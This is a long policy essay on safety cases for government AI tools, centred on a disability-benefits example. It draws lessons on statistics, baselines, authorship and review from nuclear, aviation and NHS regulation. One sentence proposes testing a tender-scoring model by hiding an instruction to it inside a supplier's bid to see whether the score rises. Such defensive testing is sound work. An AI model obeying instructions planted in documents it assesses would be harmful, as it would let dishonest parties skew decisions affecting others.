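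| Clean cases | 95% upper bound on the rate | Wrongful denials in 2 million claims |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 20,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 200 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 20 |

A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the agency would need about 4,700 cases with no other errors to support the same limit. If it fixes the tool after finding an error, it has to run the test again on fresh claims.

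By the same arithmetic, proving aviation's number by flying would take 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure, so manufacturers instead calculate how often parts fail and in what combinations. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems, and lets manufacturers rely partly on a disciplined development process to keep design errors out. A language model isn't built from parts with known failure rates, so its safety case has to rely more on tests of its behaviour.

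The 3/*n* rule also depends on assumptions that can easily fail for benefit claims. It assumes that the cases are independent. If the 3,000 test files came from 30 clinics, and each clinic used the same phrases in all its records, the agency might have learned little more than how the tool handles 30 styles of writing. In the worst case the bound would be 3/30, or 1 in 10. The rule also assumes that future claims will resemble the test claims. They may not if the rules change, a new illness spreads, or claimants' lawyers learn which words lead to favourable results. Lee and colleagues warn in general terms that statistical arguments are sensitive to these two assumptions, and to biased data and poorly chosen measures. Finally, the rule assumes that the panel recognises every failure, which is doubtful when medical records are thin.

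An average failure rate can hide a much higher rate in one group. If 60 of the 3,000 claimants needed an interpreter, a test with no failures supports an upper bound no lower than 1 in 20 on the failure rate for people like them.

An agency can multiply the tool's error rate by the officers' miss rate only if officers are as likely to catch the tool's errors as any others. In that case, if the tool wrongly recommends denial in 1 claim in 50 and officers miss 1 error in 20, the process should fail in 1 claim in 1,000. But the claims that mislead the tool are often the ones that would mislead a person, such as a claim from someone whose pain does not show on a scan. If officers missed half of the tool's errors, the rate would be 1 in 100. The FAA warns that aircraft failures assumed to be independent may not be so in practice, and calls for specific studies to check.

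Even an excellent accuracy test supports only part of the top claim. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a fragment of an argument that an AI system would not help people carry out cyberattacks. All seven parts of the fragment had to be true. Treating the parts as independent, they needed 99.3% confidence in each to be 95% confident in the whole. An argument with several separate lines of support for the same claim might justify more confidence overall.

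By the same reasoning, 95% confidence in each of the agency's five sub-claims would leave only 77% confidence that all five hold. To have 95% confidence in all five together, the agency would need about 99% in each, which would raise the number of clean cases needed for a limit of 1 in 1,000 from 3,000 to about 4,600. This treats a test's confidence level as a degree of belief, which is a simplification. The agency could reach 99% for accuracy by testing more cases, but it is hard to see what would justify 99% confidence that a process does not discriminate. Barrett and colleagues concluded that credible numbers are very difficult to obtain, but that trying to produce them improves the safety case.

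### Harms that are not accidents

The safety case method needs some adjustment to cover a benefits tool, because most of the harm such a tool could do is unlike an explosion or a crash.

Unlawful discrimination may not be visible in any single file, because each denial can look reasonable even when one group receives far more of the wrong ones. The agency would need about 1,100 claimants from each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that a process wrongly denies 4% of one and 2% of the other. It would also need to know which group each claimant belongs to, which is impossible if it does not record, for instance, claimants' race. Statistics cannot settle whether a difference is unlawful, which is a legal question. An agency could not argue that a little unlawful discrimination is tolerable because removing it would be expensive, or because its officers already discriminated just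 as much. For this harm, the safety case needs an absolute claim and a legal argument, with the error rates as evidence.

The 3/*n* rule is of little use for privacy, because a tool could process 3,000 claims without incident and then expose every claimant's medical records at once. Evidence about what the tool cannot do is better. Lee and colleagues give the example of a claim that a system cannot connect to external databases or the internet, which engineers can check by inspecting the system and attacking it. This kind of evidence is much closer to traditional safety engineering than the rest of the benefits case, but it doesn't cover some losses of privacy. Even if no record left the agency, the tool's summary could show an officer details of a claimant's psychiatric history that have nothing to do with the claim.

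A wrongful denial that the agency later reverses is the hardest of these harms to count. The claimant eventually gets the right decision and the back payment, but may have lost their home or gone without treatment in the meantime. If the safety case counted only denials upheld on appeal, a slow and exhausting appeals process would make the tool look safer. Suppose 2,000 people receive wrongful denials, 60% of them appeal, and three-quarters of those appeals succeed. The agency would correct 900 of the errors. Of the 1,100 that remained, 800 would be cases where the claimant never appealed. The case should therefore count every wrongful denial on the day the agency issues it, and use successful appeals only as evidence about how long the harm lasts.

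A safety case can cover all three harms, but each harm needs different kinds of evidence. The agency cannot sensibly combine the three harms into one figure like aviation's.

### Safer than what?

An absolute limit on errors can block a tool that would reduce them. Suppose officers working alone wrongly deny 5% of the people who qualify, and officers with the tool wrongly deny 3%. A limit of 1% would block the tool, and officers would wrongly deny 2,000 more people for every 100,000 eligible claimants than they would with it. The agency can avoid this problem by claiming instead that the new process is no worse than the old one. This claim also suits decisions with no agreed right answer, since the agency can still compare two ways of making them.

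No test can show that two error rates are exactly equal, so the agency has to state how much higher an error rate it would accept from the new process, perhaps half a percentage point. If both processes really had an error rate of 5%, the agency would need about 23,000 eligible claimants in each to have an 80% chance of showing that the new one was within that margin. Putting the same claims through both processes would reduce the number of claimants needed.

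A bigger objection is that the present process may itself be poor, in which case a system that is no worse would still be bad. Recent history at the Social Security Administration shows that it can be hard to tell how well a process is working. The agency says that initial decisions arrive 40 days faster than in January 2025 and that waits for hearings have reached historic lows. But Savin, Freitag and Borus argue in *Social Security unraveling* (2026) that changes to staffing, policy and administration are making disability benefits much harder to get. Nextgov's *Accessing Social Security disability benefits became harder in 2025, researchers find* (2026) describes research by Savin which found that the push towards online services and the use of AI on the phone lines made it difficult for some people to reach the agency.

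Both accounts could be true. SSA's figures measure speed and output, not accuracy. Savin's research is qualitative, so it can show how people struggled but not how many did. A safety case would need a baseline for how often the present process denies people who qualify, and neither source provides one. Even that error rate would exclude people who give up before filing a claim, whichever process the agency used.

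Baselines can also drift. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that when AI developers measure risk against shifting baselines, the total can rise unnoticed. This could happen at the benefits agency if it compared each new version of the tool only with the previous one. If each upgrade were allowed to add half a percentage point to the error rate, six upgrades could add three points and all would pass. The agency can prevent this by keeping the original human process as the baseline and setting an absolute ceiling on the error rate. The ceiling should be high enough to allow a real improvement on a poor process, and the agency can lower it as the process gets better.

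### An Australian test on government tenders

Lee and colleagues applied this kind of comparison to a government's evaluation of suppliers' bids for public contracts. Two officials normally score each bid independently, then settle their differences by discussion or with a third person's help. In the pilot, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of the two officials. The team gave it the bid and the scoring criteria but did not train it on past decisions, since that would have made its scores match the officials' for the wrong reason.

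The team claimed that the new process was "at least as safe, fair, and reliable as the prior human-only process". They did not try to prove that the AI's scores were correct, because no one can say for certain what score a bid deserves. For evidence, they prepared 200 synthetic tenders from historical scoring rubrics and had both human pairs and human-AI pairs assess them under the same protocol. The human pairs were inconsistent in 3.0% of their assessments, and the human-AI pairs in 2.8%. With 95% confidence, the human-AI rate was also below the 5% acceptance threshold the team had set in advance. They concluded that the government could safely adopt the AI reviewer, with continued monitoring.

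The case is clear enough for an outsider to check, but the evidence supports a much weaker claim than the one made. Reviewers can score consistently and still agree on the wrong score. The team say they measured fairness, but they report no figure for it. The published result covers only one of the nine dimensions in their definition of risk, which include security, privacy and fairness.

The team defines the quantity under test as the difference between the two processes, which is −0.2 percentage points, but applies the 5% threshold to the AI pair's own rate of 2.8%. The two tests differ, because a five-point margin on the difference would have let the inconsistency rise from 3% to 8%. The team also gives no reason for choosing 5%.

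The sample is also small. If the rates are the share of tenders on which reviewers disagreed, 2.8% of 200 is between five and six tenders, and the AI's advantage is less than half a tender. A simple calculation on that basis gives a 95% upper bound slightly above 5%, so the process would narrowly miss the threshold. A finer measure, such as the gap between scores, could give a tighter bound.

The team saw no need to defend its choice of baseline, because procurement policy already accepts evaluation by two humans. That acceptance shows that the old process is lawful and familiar, but not that it picks the right suppliers. In their own review of 112 studies, Lee and colleagues criticise other safety cases for relying on comparisons without establishing how well anyone had checked the baseline system.

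Some of these gaps would be easy to close. The team could plant bids with known faults, such as a missing certificate or a price that does not add up, and count how many each pair finds. They could submit bids that are identical except for the supplier's name or size. They could also hide an instruction to the model inside a bid, as a dishonest supplier might, and see whether the score goes up.

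## Who writes the case: the agency, the vendor or both

Researchers wrote the safety case for the Australian tender tool. If a government bought such a tool for everyday use, the supplier, the department that relies on the tool's scores, or both would have to write the case.

Industries that already use safety cases build on the Robens committee's principle that whoever creates and controls a risk must also justify it. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) cites a similar rule, the first of the International Atomic Energy Agency's fundamental safety principles, that the prime responsibility for safety lies with whoever is responsible for the facility or activity that gives rise to the risk. A practical reason for this is that an organisation that has to write down why its plant is safe may discover that it isn't, and is in a position to fix it.

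### How nuclear and aviation regulators divide the work

In Britain, the company that holds a nuclear site's licence (the licensee) both writes and owns the safety case, according to ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026). ONR's current guide for inspectors allows contractors to draft parts of the case, but the licensee remains legally responsible even if it names one of its managers as "safety case owner". The licensee has to understand the case, including its assumptions and the operating limits that follow from them. It needs people who can judge contractors' work and act on it, and it must involve the case's future users in preparing it. A licensee that uses AI to draft the text or the arguments should disclose this and check the results.

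ONR issued this guide in June 2026, after a government review called for simpler safety cases. ONR wants licensees to use their safety cases to run the plant, rather than produce them mainly to satisfy the regulator. An operator that only files a case written by an outside firm misses that purpose, even if the analysis is good.

In the United States, the company that wants to run a reactor submits the safety analysis to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Under the NRC's quality assurance rules, the company can delegate work to contractors but remains responsible for it. A reactor designer can also ask the NRC to certify a standard design. A power company can then rely on that design in its own application and add the analysis of its site and organisation. Southern Nuclear did this for two reactors at Vogtle, Georgia, using Westinghouse's AP1000 design.

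Aviation divides the work similarly. The manufacturer shows that the design complies, and the FAA checks, partly through the manufacturer's own staff. The airline is responsible for operation, including maintenance and crew training. Under US rules, it is primarily responsible for the airworthiness of its aircraft even if it pays another company to maintain them. An airline could not reassess for itself whether the wings are strong enough, and the manufacturer does not control how each airline trains its pilots.

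### Three possible authors for a federal AI tool

In the disability example, the vendor knows how it trained and tested the model, and it decides when to update the tool. The agency knows its claimants and staff, and it decides which claims the tool reads, how many claims each officer handles and what happens after a denial. Each controls part of the risk, so the duty-holder principle alone does not settle who should write the case.

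The best reason to have the vendor write the safety case alone is that it holds evidence nobody else has and can do the work once for every customer. It can also change the product if it finds a fault while writing the case. But the vendor has a conflict of interest because it wants to make the sale, and it would have to make claims about things it neither sees nor controls, such as whether officers stay alert and how long appeals take. A sensible vendor would protect itself by narrowing the claim, perhaps to "accurate when a qualified officer reviews every recommendation". Nobody would then have to show that officers review every recommendation properly.

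A vendor writing a safety case alone would have freedom to choose what the case covers, similar to the freedom that manufacturers have under British medical device law. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) decides whether software is a medical device largely from the purpose that the manufacturer gives in its instructions, labels and marketing. *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (MHRA, 2026) gives the example of two tools that work identically, both summarising a conversation between a clinician and a patient. Only the tool whose maker advertises that it guides diagnosis is a medical device, because the other's maker presents it as an administrative aid. The MHRA does reject disclaimers that contradict the rest of the marketing.

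Current federal policy is closer to having the agency write the case, since M-25-21 makes the agency complete the impact assessment. The strongest argument for agency authorship is accountability. A claimant whose claim is wrongly denied appeals against the agency, not the software company, and the agency can restrict the tool or stop using it. Writing the case would also force the agency to learn about the system it had bought.

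An agency working alone would lack much of the evidence, however. Tests on closed claims would not show what data the vendor trained the model on, or whether the next version will behave like the current one. Lee and colleagues point out that AI applications often depend on models that another company maintains and may update without notice. The application's owner therefore cannot assume that it is still running the version it assessed. If twenty agencies bought the same tool, each would also have to repeat the same basic tests, and the smallest would probably do them badly.

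In a joint arrangement, the vendor writes a safety case for the product and the agency writes one for its use, drawing on the vendor's evidence. For the disability tool, they could divide the evidence like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence from the vendor | Evidence from the agency |
|---|---|---|
| The tool seldom recommends denying someone who clearly qualifies | Test results by type of record, known weaknesses and a summary of the training data | Results on its own closed claims |
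| Officers catch most wrong recommendations | Examples of errors that look convincing | Trials with planted errors, at a realistic caseload |
| The process does not unlawfully discriminate | Tests on pairs of files that differ in one personal detail | Error rates among its own claimants, and a legal review |
| Medical records stay inside the agency's systems | The design of the service and the results of security tests | Network tests and access logs |
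| The agency finds and reverses wrongful denials quickly | Prompt notice of faults that other customers find | Appeal results and random re-checks |

The main danger of a joint case is circular reasoning. The vendor may argue that occasional errors are acceptable because officers will catch them, while the agency argues that an officer can handle 12 claims a day because the tool is rarely wrong. Both documents could look complete even if nobody had tested whether officers with that workload catch the errors the tool makes.

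One party therefore has to be responsible for the combined argument. The agency is the better choice because it decides whether to use the tool and can withdraw it. The vendor would still be responsible for the accuracy and completeness of the evidence it supplied.

### England's two safety cases for health software

Since 2009, England's National Health Service (NHS) has used a joint arrangement in which both the manufacturer of a health IT system and the hospital or other organisation that deploys it must produce a clinical safety case. The standard DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 applies to the deploying organisation. Each must have a clinical safety officer, a clinician with some training in digital safety, to oversee the work.

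A manufacturer can reuse one safety case for all its customers, but each customer has to assess the product in its own setting. According to *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026), the manufacturer must connect its case to the customer's by giving the customer its safety case report and identifying any "transferred" risk controls, which are precautions it relies on the customer to take. For example, a prescribing system might be safe only if the hospital keeps its list of patients' allergies up to date. The customer then has to assess these controls and put them in place. Making the manufacturer write down what it expects of the customer reduces the danger of circular reasoning.

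NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health bodies must at present only "have regard to" the two standards, although Shahidipour describes both as mandatory. Parliament has since strengthened the underlying law by replacing that phrase with a duty to comply, in force since July 2025, and by allowing standards to bind IT suppliers, in force since February 2026. NHS England expects to use these powers when it revises the standards, whose current versions date from 2018. Its consultation on the revision closed on 11 September 2026, according to the NHS standards directory. Participants in its focus groups wanted the requirements to stay mandatory, and every group identified gaps in the standards, including on AI.

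The two standards already apply to AI tools that listen to a consultation and draft the clinician's notes. The second version of NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* told organisations to complete their own DCB0160 case and to make sure the supplier had completed DCB0129, even for a pilot. The hazards to consider included missing or incorrect information in the notes, and speech recognition that works less well for some accents. NHS England also told organisations to collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.

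These safety cases became more important in July 2026, when the MHRA confirmed that tools which only transcribe or summarise a consultation for a clinician to check are not medical devices. The law firm Bird & Bird notes in *Ambient scribing in the NHS* that suppliers of such tools must still meet the clinical safety standards. The Royal College of Physicians worried that the decision would leave the burden on individual clinicians and hospitals instead of sharing it within a regulated framework.

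NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* helps buyers by letting NHS organisations read the evidence that each supplier submitted. It listed 30 suppliers in October 2026. NHS England checks that each submission is complete but does not endorse the product, and the local organisation still makes all decisions about assurance. Not every buyer has insisted on evidence. Tech Monitor reported that NHS England had told healthcare providers to stop using note-taking tools that did not meet national standards, after finding that several were still in widespread use.

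### Compliance in the health service

The best evidence on compliance comes from Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*. In early 2025 they sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations, asking how many digital tools each was using and how many had the two required safety cases. The replies covered 14,747 deployments, counting a product once for every organisation that used it. Among deployments with usable data, 17.3% had both and 70.1% had neither.

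About three-quarters of deployments had no manufacturer's safety case on record, and 78% had no safety case from the organisation using the tool. One organisation said it did not ask for the manufacturer's case when buying software, because suppliers should provide it by default, and did not record whether they had. No central body monitors compliance.

A missing document does not prove that a tool is unsafe or that nobody checked it, and some of the software is older than the standards. Two of the four researchers also sell clinical safety services, so they would benefit from stricter enforcement. But the organisations reported the figures themselves, and the figures may overstate compliance because organisations that kept no central record of their tools often could not answer. Full compliance is possible, since 13 organisations reported it, including one with 50 tools.

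Oskrochi and colleagues did not assess the quality of the safety cases that existed. They warn that some organisations adapt a template as little as possible or adopt another organisation's case without tailoring it. Manufacturers sometimes provide the template. Concentric Health's *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template*, for a product that records patients' consent to treatment, leaves a blank for the name of the healthcare organisation. A template like this can save a hospital a lot of routine work, but it becomes a problem if the hospital fills in its name without asking how its own staff will use the product.

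The researchers later looked for the causes of poor compliance, in a study that BMJ Group summarised in August 2026. They found that organisations understood the standards poorly, had weak governance and assurance, and treated the clinical safety officer's job as an extra duty for staff with other posts. NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services, had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time officers on average. The earlier survey found an average of 107 tools per trust, or about 80 per full-time officer. The officers' training typically lasts only 9 to 12 hours.

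The NHS experience suggests that if a federal agency split the safety case with a vendor, the agency would need enough staff to write its half, and somebody would have to check that both halves existed. It does not show that dividing the work was a mistake, since hospitals that cannot complete their own half would struggle even more to write the whole case.

### What an agency needs in order to own a case

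Nuclear regulators use the term "intelligent customer" for an organisation that can safely rely on contractors' work. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) defines it as one that knows when it needs outside work, can specify and supervise that work, and can evaluate the result before accepting it. ONR prefers the people who do this to be direct employees, but it also accepts contractors who are embedded in the organisation and work under its procedures. ONR says decisions about contractors contributed directly to events including the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and the 2005 fire at the Buncefield oil depot in England.

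For the disability tool, the agency would need people who could challenge the vendor's evidence. A senior adjudicator might notice that the vendor had tested the tool on tidy hospital letters but not on scanned notes from a small clinic. A statistician could ask how many of the test claims involved mental illness. The agency would also need a security specialist, a lawyer and someone who understands language models well enough to recognise a weak test, even if that person couldn't build a model.

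These people would need access to the test results themselves, not only a summary. Suppose the vendor reports that the tool was right on 97% of 10,000 test claims. If 200 of the 300 errors involved the 1,000 claimants with a mental illness, the error rate would be 20% for those claimants and about 1% for everyone else, and the overall figure would not show the difference. The agency would also need to know which version of the model the vendor tested, with what settings, and whether the vendor discarded any unfavourable runs. If the vendor considers some of this material confidential, the agency's staff could inspect it under a nondisclosure agreement.

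The agency has to secure its rights to this information before it signs the contract, while it can still choose another vendor. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to NHS leaders, advises that contracts for note-taking tools should include rights to monitor performance, audit compliance and manage changes, including when the vendor updates the model. A federal agency should also ask for notice of serious faults that other customers find, and for help in investigating a wrong decision. A contract can make the vendor pay for some failures, but the agency would still be responsible for its decisions about claimants.

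Federal agencies vary widely in their ability to do this work. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) compares agencies' compliance plans, most of them from autumn 2025. The Department of Homeland Security and the Labor Department had fairly developed systems for reviewing AI, and the General Services Administration, which buys and runs technology for much of the government, had a dedicated AI safety team. A small agency that supervises offenders in Washington, DC, was still working out its procedures. Some Chief AI Officers have their own staff and technical expertise, while others are temporary or combine the job with unrelated duties. No common rule sets their qualifications or resources.

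Langevin's comparison covers procedures and committees more than committee members' skills, so it does not show how many agencies could challenge a vendor's tests. GAO found a shortage of skilled staff at the IRS, which suggests that even large agencies may struggle to do so. An agency without skilled staff could still sign a vendor's safety case, but it would not own the case in ONR's sense.

### When many agencies buy the same model

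The division of work is hardest to apply to general-purpose models, because the vendor may not know what its customers will do with them. Suppose three agencies buy the same language model. One agency's press office uses it to summarise news coverage, a benefits agency uses it to summarise medical records for disability officers, and an immigration agency uses it to translate interviews with asylum seekers. All three rely on the same document from the vendor, which reports that 98% of the model's summaries of news articles and business reports left out nothing important.

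That may be all the evidence the press office needs, since it uses the model in much the way the vendor tested it and a missed article does little harm. The benefits agency handles 2 million claims a year, so even if the 2% failure rate held for medical records, 40,000 summaries a year would leave out something important. The rate may well be higher, because medical records are longer and messier than news articles. The immigration agency has no relevant evidence, because the vendor's test did not involve translation.

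The vendor could say exactly what it tested, on which kinds of document and with which version of the model, and list the precautions it expects customers to take. It could not have written a separate safety case for every possible use, so each agency would compare its own use with the vendor's tests and precautions and do its own tests wherever they did not match.

An agency often buys a finished tool from a firm that built it on another company's model. The English standards allow for this. Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 1* (2025) quotes a passage of DCB0129 that requires a manufacturer to give its safety case report to the receiving organisation, which may be another manufacturer. In the disability example, the model's developer would supply evidence about the model, the toolmaker would use it in a case for reading medical records, and the agency would use the toolmaker's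 case in its own. The toolmaker would need a contract with the developer that let it pass on the evidence, or the agency might never see it.

If agencies all relied on one vendor document, a mistake in the vendor's tests would also end up in every agency's case. The document would not become twenty times as credible because twenty agencies accepted it, especially if each assumed that the others had checked it. But if one agency found a fault, the others could benefit from hearing about it.

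Oskrochi and colleagues recommend a central database of manufacturers' safety cases, and a way for NHS organisations to share their own assessments and warn one another of incidents. Lee and colleagues propose a registry for government agencies to share verified safety cases. In the United States, GSA would be an obvious candidate to run one, since it already offers agencies general-purpose AI through a shared platform, USAi.gov. A central team could examine the vendor's evidence once, which would help small agencies most. But the benefits agency would still have to find out what its own officers do when a summary leaves out the one hospital visit that proves a claim.

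## Who reviews and accepts the case

Approval includes checking whether the evidence supports the claim, accepting the risk that remains, and giving permission to operate. A central team that checked vendors' evidence for many agencies would do only the first of these jobs. In the disability example, a statistician might confirm that the tests support the agency's limit of one wrongful denial per 1,000 claims. An accountable official must then decide whether faster decisions are worth that many errors, because statistics cannot settle that question. Even if the official accepts the risk, someone else may have the power to stop the tool.

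Under M-25-21, one agency employee reviews the impact assessment and another accepts the risk. The agency then needs no further permission. Nuclear and aviation regulators divide this work differently.

| | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (US) | Office for Nuclear Regulation (UK) | Federal Aviation Administration (US) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks the argument | NRC staff, then a committee of outside experts | The company's own independent assessors, then ONR's specialists | FAA engineers and authorised employees of the manufacturer |
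| Who accepts the remaining risk | The commission | The company, which stays legally responsible | The FAA, mostly in advance through its rules |
| Who grants permission | The commission, by issuing a licence | ONR, by licence and later consents | The FAA, by certifying the design and then each aircraft |

The NRC accepts the risk and grants permission in a single decision. Before it issues an operating licence, it must find that the plant will operate in line with the application and the law, and that there is "reasonable assurance" of public safety, according to eCFR's *Issuance of operating license*. Before it issues a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation, it must also hold a hearing and receive a report from its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, according to CustomsMobile's *Issuance of combined licenses*.

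These outside checks are shrinking. An executive order of May 2025 told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to cut the committee's functions to the legal minimum and focus its reviews on issues that are "unique, novel and noteworthy". *Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act*, from the Office of Rep. Harshbarger, describes a bill that would let the NRC decide which applications the committee reviews, so that the committee spends less time on settled matters. The executive order also led to a rulemaking, which the Federal Register (2026) published in April, to streamline the hearing that the law requires before a construction permit is issued, even if nobody objects to the plant.

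A regulator may also be pressured not to use its power to refuse. American Nuclear Society's *House E&C Democratic members question the DOE* (2025) describes a letter from members of Congress about reports that an official on loan from the Department of Energy had told NRC leaders to "rubber stamp" reactor projects from the energy and defence departments. The NRC has since made it easier to reuse those departments' test data. But according to *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), its October 2026 rule requires applicants to identify any difference in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, and the NRC still does its own evaluation. Agencies that share a vendor's evidence could follow the same approach.

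In Britain, a nuclear company first reviews its safety case internally, using assessors who did not write it. The company also consults a nuclear safety committee on important proposals, and if it intends to reject the committee's advice, it must tell the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) why. ONR's specialists then examine selected parts of the case, and ONR decides whether to allow the next step, such as restarting a reactor after maintenance. The company remains responsible for the risk even after ONR gives permission.

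### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA could not employ enough specialists to check every part of every new aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to make findings on its behalf. This delegation can fail, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX.

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. On a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, false readings from one sensor on each aircraft triggered MCAS repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

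About 1,500 Boeing employees had authority to act for the FAA, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people supervised them. At first the FAA's own engineers kept most of the MAX certification plans, which covered different parts of the aircraft. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 plans to Boeing's authorised staff, the Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020.

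Boeing originally presented MCAS as a modest addition to an existing system. It could move the horizontal tail by about 0.6 degrees at a time, and only at high speed. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The inspector general found that some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not. An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that separate groups at the FAA received information about MCAS in fragments, which made it hard for anyone to see what the system could do.

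Deception was part of the problem. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that sets training requirements. The group left MCAS out of its report, and it was also missing from airlines' manuals and training. A jury acquitted one of the pilots of fraud in 2022.

Boeing also assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would recognise a wrong MCAS movement and correct it within seconds. It therefore rated such a failure as less than catastrophic and let the system rely on one sensor. On the flights that crashed, the pilots had to deal with several alarms at once. The disability agency would be reasoning similarly if it assumed that its officers would catch the tool's errors.

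Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can change the flight path without the pilot's input. Before the FAA delegates a finding on a critical design feature, it must review the assumptions about how pilots will respond. The FAA also approves the employees who will act on its behalf, and the Act forbids their managers from interfering with that work.

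An expert panel created by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised to better protect its authorised staff, but that managers could still retaliate against them through pay and layoff rankings. An agency employee who reviews an impact assessment under M-25-21 could face the same pressure. The FAA took over the final certification of each new MAX in 2019, but in September 2025 it let Boeing's staff resume that work in alternate weeks.

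### A department that approves its own nuclear facilities

The closest parallel to an agency judging its own AI is the Department of Energy (DOE), which owns nuclear weapons plants and laboratories and pays contractors to run them. Under the regulation 10 CFR Part 830, the contractor writes a safety analysis and DOE approves it. The analysis and the controls that follow from it make up the safety basis. The contractor may not start operating a new facility or a major modification until DOE has issued a report approving its safety basis, according to eCFR's *DOE approval of safety basis*. *DOE-STD-1104-2016* (2016) contains the requirements for DOE's review of the safety basis.

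This is stricter than M-25-21, because one organisation writes the analysis, another reviews it, and operation has to wait for the result. But DOE is also responsible for producing the weapons, so it has a strong interest in approving the work. Congress established the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988 to give DOE independent advice. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) suggests that Congress may have been acknowledging that internal overseers might trade safety against other goals.

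The board has about 110 staff and oversees about 100 facilities at ten sites. It cannot make rules, impose penalties or forbid an operation. Its influence comes from publishing recommendations, which the energy secretary must answer in writing, and from reporting unresolved problems to Congress.

The board's staff have found gaps in safety analyses that DOE was responsible for approving. In 2024 the board reported that Los Alamos National Laboratory had not analysed some possible accidents, such as a vehicle going off a steep cliff, in moving radioactive material around the site. At a planned plutonium plant in South Carolina, it questioned the assumption that workers would notice a spill or fire with their own senses and leave before receiving any radiation dose. GAO also describes management failures at the board. Assessments in 2018 blamed a divisive relationship among its members for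 poor performance and low morale. By 2025 the board had addressed 36 of 41 recommendations for improvement.

DOE can reject the board's advice, as it did with a 2019 recommendation on tritium facilities at the Savannah River Site. It has also disputed the board's access. After a conflict between the two agencies, Congress had them write a memorandum of understanding, which they signed in 2022.

The board has since lost its quorum. It should have five members and needs at least three to have one. It fell to two in January 2025, when its chair retired (DNFSB Office of the Inspector General, 2025), and a second departure in October left only Patricia Lee (Shetty, *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, 2025). GAO (2025) had warned that a one-member board could lose its ability to issue recommendations or hold hearings. The Spokesman-Review, citing GAO, reported that after a year without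 a quorum the board would be able to give only nonbinding advice. The Arms Control Association, an advocacy group, said in a November 2026 event announcement that the White House had failed to nominate enough members (*Virtual Briefing*, 2026).

The Board's access to information worsened over the same period. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) told Congress in July that DOE had refused none of its written requests in the previous six months. The following January, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) reported delays but no formal refusals. In July 2026, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) reported eight explicit refusals in six months and called its access problems "the most significant in its history". It had been unable to review the safety of electrical testers that workers use on nuclear explosives at the Pantex Plant in Texas. DOE had also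 withheld the technical reviews behind its decision to exempt two Pantex projects from the Part 830 safety basis requirements, saying the reviews were for internal use.

DOE's stated reasons were that some meetings were only for its own staff and contractors, and that some documents were drafts or concerned facilities outside the board's remit. A DOE memorandum of March 2026 asserted that the secretary could refuse access to matters outside the board's jurisdiction. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) replied in April that the law requires "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever the board considers necessary. The law allows the secretary to refuse only people who lack a security clearance or do not need the access for their duties. In November, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) described the dispute at the Nevada nuclear site, where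 the board said it could not see unredacted reports, schedules of highly hazardous activities or operational databases.

This shows the weakness of a reviewer that can only advise, though it doesn't prove that the facilities have become less safe. The NRC can withhold a licence if it cannot get a document it needs, so the applicant has a reason to hand the document over. DOE's plants keep running whether or not the board sees the papers. Without a quorum, an advisory board also loses much of its power to criticise, whereas a licensing body may be unable to approve anything, which frustrates applicants.

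DOE has also proposed a rule that would streamline how it approves safety documents for advanced reactor projects, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *DOE proposes changes to its worker safety and health regulations* (2026). DOE says the rule will not reduce protections for workers.

### Why authors need critics

An honest author with full access to the evidence can still write a misleading safety case. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in 1990 that people who want to reach a conclusion still try to be rational, and reach it only if they can build a justification that would persuade a neutral observer. This is a danger for safety cases because their authors have to build that kind of justification. The disability agency's author would probably examine a bad test result closely and find a reason why the sample was unusual, but accept a good result from an equally unusual sample without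 checking it further.

Critics can correct for this if finding flaws is their job. Barrett and colleagues recommend that people inside and outside the developer challenge safety cases with the explicit goal of finding faults in the reasoning. For the disability tool, a critic could assume that the tool wrongly denies many people and ask how the tests might have missed those errors. The critic would soon need to look at claimants with thin medical records.

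In experiments that Charlan Nemeth and colleagues published in 2001, groups with a genuine dissenter produced more original ideas than groups in which someone had been told to play devil's advocate. This is a reason to bring in reviewers who have no stake in the tool and can form their own view, rather than ask a member of the project team to raise objections at the last meeting.

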